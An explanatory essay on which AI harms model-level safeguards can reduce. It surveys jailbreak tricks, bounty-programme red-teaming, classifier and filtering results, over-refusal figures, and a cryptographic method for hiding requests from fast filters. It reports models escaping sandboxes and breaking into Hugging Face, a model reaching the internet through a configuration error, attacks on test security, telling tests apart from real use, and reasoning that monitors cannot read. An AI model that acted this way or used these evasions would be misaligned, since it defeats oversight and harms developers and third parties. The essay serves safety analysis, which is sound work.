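# Which AI Harms Safeguards on Models Can Reduce, and Which They Cannot

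## Safeguards on AI models and what "reducible in principle" means

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, try to keep those models from causing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous material from the training data, filter what users type and what the models answer, and restrict who may use them. These safeguards work much better on some harms than on others, and they might never reduce certain harms, however good they became. People disagree about which harms those are. The disagreement matters in practice because a law that demands better safeguards does nothing about a harm that safeguards cannot reduce.

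Suppose a person with no training in biology asks a model how to grow and spread a pathogen. Any harm that follows would depend on the model supplying knowledge the person lacked, so a model that withholds that knowledge closes one path to a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to judge how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop such novices.

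Suppose a small firm that used to pay a freelance writer for product descriptions now gets decent ones from ChatGPT. The firm hasn't asked for anything forbidden, but if enough firms do the same, demand for writers falls. There are signs that this has happened. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT conversations with job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. From early 2023 to early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample and about 1.3% of Upwork postings.

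Those figures do not prove that ChatGPT use reduced the freelance share. The two datasets do not follow the same clients, and 20 of the 63 categories of work did not fit the pattern of heavy ChatGPT use and shrinking freelance share. Other evidence is mixed too. The literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an estimated 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but also a Danish study in which AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment. The size of this harm is therefore uncertain. But if AI does reduce the demand for writers, it does so by working well, which a filter that detects misconduct would not flag.

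### Four kinds of safeguard

A model-level safeguard is a measure that the developer applies to a model or to people's access to it. There are four kinds. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes how each works.

The most familiar safeguard is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer shows it examples of the behaviour it should copy, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until the model refuses, for example, to give bomb-making instructions. This training changes how the model uses an ability but doesn't remove the ability, so a cleverly reworded request can sometimes still elicit it.

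In data filtering, the developer removes certain documents, such as detailed accounts of how to build a weapon, before the model learns from them. A user can still paste the missing knowledge into a request, and the model may work out some of it from ordinary chemistry.

Input and output filtering doesn't change the model itself. It adds a classifier, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In the simplest version, the classifier is a second language model instructed to say whether a text contains harmful content. Some classifiers check an answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

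Access control limits who may use a model or one of its capabilities. For example, a developer might give verified medical researchers working on vaccines a version that discusses pathogens more freely, and give everyone else a more restricted version.

Developers usually combine these safeguards because each covers gaps in the others. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence, which a classifier that processes only text cannot tell apart, so an identity check adds information about who is asking. Fewer safeguards apply when a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer's own filters and access rules run on its servers and do not apply to downloaded copies. The effects of training and data filtering remain in the model, but users can undo much of the training with a modest amount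 of further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Writers define "model-level" differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term only for changes to the model itself and calls monitoring and access restrictions "system-level". For deciding which harms safeguards can reduce, it is more useful to separate what a developer can do with its own model from what somebody else has to do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also groups the measures broadly. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, the code's examples include filtering training data, changing a model's behaviour and giving access to it in stages.

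Many useful measures are not safeguards on models. Some apply to the product around the model. For example, a hospital that uses AI to suggest diagnoses can require a doctor to approve each one. Others act on the market by changing what companies gain or lose from their choices. Liability for accidents makes it more expensive to rush, and competition law can stop one seller from buying up its rivals. The state can also act directly, by paying for retraining or by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening would hinder the novice trying to make a pathogen even if every model answered every question, so even when safeguards on models can reduce a harm, they should not always be the only measure used against it.

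### Accidents, misuse and structure

People usually sort AI risks by cause. For some years the standard division was between misuse, in which people put AI to unethical ends, and accidents, in which systems behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment in which people act, so changing one actor's behaviour leaves the risk about the same.

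Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one reading of its origins, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as designed, and no one was misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe placed several possible effects of AI in the same class, including worker displacement, the erosion of privacy, and monopolies that form because AI favours large firms.

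Later schemes keep this outline but change the categories. Bengio and colleagues use malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Shah and colleagues split accidents into misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, in which it does not know that its output will lead to harm. They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. They keep structural risks as a fourth area but exclude them from the paper's scope, arguing that such risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. They also call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

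Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a case that shows this overlap, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The crash was an accident in the sense that no one wanted it, but it also resulted from a choice that engineers made under market pressure.

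For this reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk rather than as a category of risks. On that view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) raises a different objection, that "accident" suggests something unforeseeable and so excuses developers who knew of a danger and went ahead. "A known side-effect is not an accident," Krueger wrote in the discussion under the post. Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah, later lead author on the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural"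 sounds more like a word that excuses everyone. A comment under the *Clarifications* post offers a finer scale from criminal law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a side effect the actor knows will follow), recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

The legal scale is probably better than the three categories for assigning blame, but neither can establish what safeguards can do, because a safeguard can prevent a harm without removing its cause. Competitive pressure helped cause the Uber crash, but a technical safeguard already in the car would have prevented it if the engineers had left it on.

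### Three meanings of "cannot reduce"

People who say that safeguards cannot reduce some harm may have quite different obstacles in mind.

People who say that safeguards cannot reduce a harm may mean that present techniques are too weak. Researchers have got models to answer forbidden questions by writing them in Morse code, by asking in languages rare in the training data, and by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but researchers keep finding new ones. This weakness may last a long time, but better methods would reduce it, and it is no reason to think that safeguards cannot reduce the harm in principle.

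They may mean that one developer cannot reduce the harm alone. If one company builds a flawless filter for questions about pathogens and a rival builds none, a novice can use the rival's model. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that the existence of effective safeguards does not ensure safety, since adoption varies among developers. This is a limit of coordination, because the technique works but the harm continues when some developers don't use it.

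Or they may mean that the harm would remain even if every developer had perfect safeguards. The displaced writer is the clearest example, because the firm would still get its product description from a model and would not hire anyone. Only this kind of limit is a limit in principle, and a harm is "reducible in principle" when no such limit applies to it.

The usual definitions of structural risk do not separate harms that safeguards fail to reduce only because companies do not coordinate from harms that safeguards cannot reduce even in principle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what happens when one agent changes its behaviour. Shah and colleagues ask whether changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented the harm. The case of the novice who can switch to a rival's model meets both definitions, because one company's restraint changes little.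 If every company showed the same restraint, though, the novice would get no help from any model. The case of the displaced writer also meets both definitions, but the writer would gain nothing even if every company showed that restraint. Calling a harm structural therefore does not show that safeguards are useless against it.

A perfect safeguard must do more than make the model do what its user wants, since some users want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that highly capable AI aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk. Shah and colleagues instead measure misuse against the developer's intent. By that standard, a perfect safeguard blocks every use the developer means to block and allows the rest. But if the developer wants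 the harmful result, or has agreed to serve a customer who does, the harm can still occur even when every safeguard works as specified.

### Holding legitimate use fixed

A harm counts as reducible only if a safeguard can reduce it while people can still do the lawful and useful things they did before. Without this condition, almost any harm would be reducible, because a model that refuses every request neither helps anyone build a weapon nor takes work from writers. Refusing every request amounts to withdrawing the model, and counting that as a safeguard would make the question trivial, since no product can do harm through its use if nobody can use it.

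Real safeguards never meet this condition exactly. The Frontier Model Forum describes over-refusal, in which a model trained hard against misuse starts refusing ordinary medical questions, and notes that classifiers tuned to catch more bad requests also block more harmless ones. The tradeoff is harder when knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. Texts on pathogens help a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a virus, and removing all such material would make the model much less useful for science and medicine. Developers can weigh a modest loss of legitimate use against the harm the safeguard prevents. When most of the protection comes from the lost use, the developer has in effect withdrawn the product for that purpose.

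The two opening cases differ under this rule. A developer can refuse the novice and still serve nearly everyone with a good reason to ask about biology, especially if it verifies which users are specialists. No filter can protect the writer this way, because the request that displaces the writer is the legitimate use. Bengio and colleagues observe that labour market risks and productivity gains often come from the same applications of AI. If all developers agreed to make their models refuse to write product descriptions, some writers might get their clients back, but only because the firms had lost the tool.

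Withdrawal may still be the right decision. In the discussion under his post, Krueger argued that with effective coordination people could forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely. The labour-market measures that Bengio and colleagues list include slower deployment to give workers time to adapt, which amounts to temporary withdrawal. They also include favouring AI that creates new tasks for people alongside the ones it automates. This proposal fits the rule better because it would not take a tool from anyone, but it is a choice about what to build rather than a safeguard on an existing model. It is also often hard to tell in advance whether a system will replace workers or complement them.

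The rule also depends on a judgement about which uses are legitimate, and people sometimes disagree. Hardly anyone defends the novice's request or objects to the product description, but surveillance is harder to judge. When a police force uses a model to search camera footage for one person's face, the resulting loss of privacy is a limit in principle if the search is legitimate. If a legislature bans such searches, the same request becomes misuse, and a developer can train its model to refuse it.

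## The case for stopping harm at the model

Supporters of safeguards on models point out that few organisations can build the most capable ones, because training them costs more than most can pay. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use the leading systems every week, so a measure that a handful of developers adopt covers all of those people. It also works without users' consent, which matters because a person who wants to make a weapon will not agree to a rule against making one.

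The argument also relies on how difficult the worst kinds of misuse are. The worry is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. Someone who already knows how to make a nerve agent has little need for a model, while people without training have the most to gain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that to help such people, a model's answers would have to be detailed and specific, cover nearly every step, and be reliable, because a novice cannot check scientific claims. So a safeguard can do a lot of good without blocking every harmful answer, as long as it leaves the novice stuck at some step.

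Suppose making some weapon takes ten steps, and at each step a novice has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer past the safeguards. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With twenty steps, it is about 0.004%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, and they chose 60% because their most successful tester got detailed answers to six questions out of ten. Their model, which they call illustrative, also allows for partial answers at the other steps. It suggests that safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude for long processes.

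The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a single trick that worked on every question would give the novice all ten answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on nearly every question in a field. Much of the testing below therefore measures whether attackers can find a universal jailbreak, rather than whether they can ever get a forbidden answer.

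### Refusal training

Developers first try to make the model itself refuse. They prepare it for disguised requests through adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to resist them. Results depend heavily on the test. Sharma and colleagues assembled thousands of disguised requests about chemical weapons, keeping only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with ordinary refusal training, blocked 14% of them.

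Newer models do better on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures are not comparable with the other company's 14%, because the two companies' tests cover different subjects and different attacks.

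Even a high refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) looked at attacks on major models released up to July 2025 and found that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have had only about a 7% chance of success, so the models would have blocked about 93% of individual attempts.

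### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic responded by putting separate programs, called classifiers, around the model. Its researchers start with a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these examples, add known ways of disguising a request, and train the classifiers on the result. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

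The 2025 system uses one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype safeguards, and estimates that 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the safeguards also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which is close to withdrawing the product.

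A second version was far more practical. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons and blocked more than 95% of attempts on the test where refusal training alone had blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested this version automatically rather than with paid attackers, so their evidence on determined human attackers comes from a different system than their evidence on added refusals and computation.

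A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, used a single classifier to read the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. It also added a first check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

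They then further reduced the computation needed for the first check by using a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

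The table compares the designs. A serious failure is an attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate checks on question and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
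| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. If the earlier design increased compute by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system increases it by less than 1%. The final system also refuses only 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share it wrongly blocks can't be higher.

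The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, over roughly 1,700 hours, and produced one serious failure. At the earlier design's rate they would have produced about four, but with numbers this small, luck could explain part of the difference. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

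A classifier of this kind also covers only the dangers that someone thought to list. Anthropic's tests dealt with a few kinds of weapon that specialists have studied for decades. For misuse in general, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Removing dangerous material before training

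Refusal training and classifiers both leave dangerous knowledge in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep that knowledge out from the start. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each on the same amount of text. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on versions from which the team had removed material related to biological weapons.

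The filter had to check hundreds of millions of documents without using much computing power. A program first searched each document for words on a list drawn from specialist biology papers, and more than 90% of documents passed at this stage. A small classifier, trained on texts that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. A stricter variant skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had caught, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

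O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss on tests of other subjects, common sense, and reading.

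Filtering has its biggest advantage when someone tries to train the knowledge back into a model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The team also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring back what the filter had kept out.

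These were small models, and the questions tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make anything, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage by searching could read it without a model, which limits the uplift. This argument is less convincing for a very capable model, which might explain a passage that its user could not understand. None of the defences the researchers tested, alone or together, withstood every attack.

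Filtering training data also works better against some harms than others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite early evidence that it does more to prevent complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, than simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. This is probably because expertise in virology depends on many specialised documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can put together an insult from ordinary words. They also note that programming skill is useful to both customers and attackers. A developer that wants to sell a coding assistant therefore can't realistically remove programming from the training data.

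### Access for vetted users

When a skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, a developer can try to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI tried this with Astra. The company judged that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. During one evaluation, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

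People who protect software need this ability too, because they have to find flaws to fix them. OpenAI therefore planned to give most users a restricted version and to open advanced security work to a small group of testers. More defenders would then get access through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that the company considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more kinds of requests.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced models to repair weaknesses before similar abilities become widely available to attackers. On this argument, tiered access can be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers, provided that defenders use the time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biology, in which a company could train a model on filtered data and let it consult a database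 of the missing knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user.

There is much less evidence for tiered access than for classifiers or filtering. *Path to Astra* gives no figures on how many attackers might pass the vetting or how many honest users it would turn away. It says the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than OpenAI eventually wants, and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. Vetting also fails if an attacker steals a trusted user's login. For now, the case for tiered access rests mainly on the shortcomings of the other safeguards.

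### When the danger is the model's own behaviour

Sometimes a model causes harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

The argument for acting at the model also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because the developer controls the training and the computers the model runs on. Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developer intends, serves the same purpose here as refusal training does against misuse. Monitoring, like the classifiers used against misuse, is a second safeguard, which catches unauthorised actions that the model attempts despite this training.

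After the break-in, OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the same evaluation. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, with the usual safeguards switched off for both. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

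It is hard to know how far such results carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in tests could still behave badly outside them. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, credits Astra with refusing more unsafe requests and fulfilling more safe ones. But it objects strongly to OpenAI drawing conclusions about alignment from how often models raised flags on simulated everyday tasks. The commentary's narrower claim, that Astra scores better on the evaluations, is safer to accept.

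OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new design that needs less computing power, but the model does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which makes that part much harder for the developer to monitor.

### Combining the layers

If two safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Combining safeguards therefore helps only to the extent that they miss different attacks.

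Anthropic's experiments give some support for combining safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. Sharma and colleagues found that 14% of a sample of prompts that attackers had sent to the 2025 prototype succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding a check on the user's message reduced this to 2%, and adding a check on the answer reduced it to 0.5%.

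OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes layers of safeguards that apply throughout a model's life, from research to use by staff and then public release. The news site EconoTimes summarised the measures in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out so that it can find gaps in the barriers. Monitors follow everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

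Before staff can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The event shows why the company wanted more than one barrier, since the monitoring caught a failure of the isolation. However, one detected failure is not enough to estimate how many others the monitors would miss, and OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

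The layers also require time and computing power. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls the added burden of the new controls substantial and describes a rule that stops a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

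In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it aspires to go further and write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it continues any major training run of this kind. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

Supporters of this view also accept that the model is a narrow point of control only while few developers can build the most capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards.

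## The case that safety depends on how a model is used

The case for safeguards on models assumes that a developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that this assumption is false for most kinds of misuse. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and the model has no access to that information.

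Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into giving away a password or opening a dangerous file. Suppose someone asks a model for a short, friendly email telling customers that a 20% discount ends tonight and that they should sign in to claim it. A shop could use the email for ordinary marketing by adding a link to its own sign-in page, but a thief could send the same text with a link to a copy of that page that records every password typed into it. The harmful part is the copied page, which the thief has no reason to show the model.

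Even a more intelligent model couldn't tell a shop's request for a discount email from a thief's, because nothing in the request shows which of them wrote it. The model can only help both or refuse both, and refusing both would take the tool from every shop to stop a few thieves. Better training might stop a jailbreak, but the thief doesn't have to get past any safeguard, because the developer wants the model to write discount emails.

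Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. A model asked to solve an equation has no information about whether it is someone's homework. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may be more effective than spreading falsehoods, as they cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one.

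The biology example is less convincing than the email. The 2024 essay said that information on making pathogens is easy to find online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. But growing cultures takes practical knowledge that people usually learn in a laboratory. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study in which leading models had more of this knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. A safeguard also doesn't need certainty to be useful, since blocking a few essential steps may be enough to stop a novice.

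Safety engineers have long judged machines by where people use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot has to limit the force of its touch, because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Some engineering standards allow engineers to assess a component apart from its use, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because the engineers had to consider every way a carmaker might install it. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

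### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these include lists of dangerous web addresses and programs that scan incoming email. A scanner can check where the link leads, which is information the model lacked. It stops the thief's email whether a person or a model wrote it, and lets the shop's email through. Against disinformation, social media companies can detect and label automated accounts.

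They still see a role for developers. They think developers can find misuse afterwards much more easily than they can prevent it one request at a time, because an account may have made hundreds of requests, and analysts can sometimes compare these with an attack that has already happened. The developer can then suspend the account. They also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by other models and tools. By this measure, they and a larger group of researchers found that open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The first finding came more than two years before models with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

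Downstream defences also impose a burden, and most of it falls on people other than the developer. For example, everyone now has to think about whether a photograph is real. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers have a moral responsibility to bear part of this burden, but say no legal tool exists to make them.

Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) turns the argument into a general policy. They describe a phishing attack as a chain of tasks: searching social media, choosing targets, writing messages and using the stolen passwords. They claim that none of these tasks is malicious in itself and that the harm lies in the combination, which exists only in the attacker's own software. That seems right for the first three tasks, but using stolen passwords is harmful in itself, and a model that recognizes it could refuse.

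Narayanan and Kapoor reject the obvious remedy of telling the model more about its user, for instance by giving it the person's search history. They object that this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have only the access it needs, and would create another store of personal data for thieves to steal. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to cope with harm from any source, to nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. However, they accept that training models to refuse has reduced harmful outputs and hinders casual attackers.

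A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also concedes that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, though the benefit would probably last only months because open-weight models are so close behind. It acknowledges that resilience needs action from many agencies and industries, and that the US federal government has a poor record of organising it. This seems a serious weakness in the paper's position. Schools, hospitals and power grids are among the systems it lists as poorly defended, so even a few months' delay may be worth a lot.

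### When the request reveals the harm

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to the first essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought Narayanan and Kapoor had made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the wider system or the setting in which people use it, that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The first essay allowed for "a few exceptions", so the two sides disagree mainly about how many there are.

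Sexual images of children are the clearest exception. The image is harmful whoever asks for it and whatever they do with it, so a model can refuse without further context. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and they say the same of reproducing memorised copyrighted text.

They originally gave sexual images made without consent as another example. Then a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image has consented, so it could refuse these images only by refusing all intimate imagery. They corrected the essay, but added that many developers refuse all nude images and that the tradeoff is worthwhile. This concession brings them close to O'Keefe, because it means a safeguard on the model can be worth having even when the request doesn't reveal the harm, provided people lose little when the model refuses everyone.

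Requests about weapons vary in how clearly they reveal their purpose. Wybitul contrasts two questions about viruses. If someone asks how to modify a virus to evade the immune system, the question alone gives a model enough reason to refuse. But someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise could be designing a vaccine or planning that same modification. Individually safe answers can also add up to harmful information.

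The text of a request is enough to decide whether to refuse it when the output itself is the harm, or when the request asks for something that hardly anyone needs for a good reason. For other requests, the developer has to weigh the misuse that refusing would prevent against the legitimate use it would block. A developer can reasonably refuse some questions about pathogens that are probably innocent, but not requests to write emails.

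### What a fast filter cannot detect

In the phishing case, whether the request is harmful depends on a fact outside the request. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter can also miss a harmful request hidden in the text itself. The proof relies on the filter using much less computation than the model it protects, as developers usually want.

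It relies on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but slow to solve. A small example is to square 2 ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows that 77 is 7 times 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 6 by 10 (one less than each prime) to get 60, divide 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2 to the power 4, which is also 16. A real puzzle uses the product of two enormous primes and a huge number of squarings. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers would not speed this up.

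The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the answer to such a puzzle unlocks it. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like a string of random digits. Language models normally use random numbers to help choose each word, so the attacker has a small model write an innocent-sounding prompt using the string in place of those numbers. The prompt reads like any other, but a program designed for this method can recover the string from its words. In the proof, the target model recovers the string, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the string from random digits, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If it lets innocent prompts through, it also lets this one through.

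The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings, and that there are too many possible innocent prompts for the filter to keep a list of them. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that some model exists for which the filter fails. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the purpose, and an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), says that the model's behaviour may be contrived.

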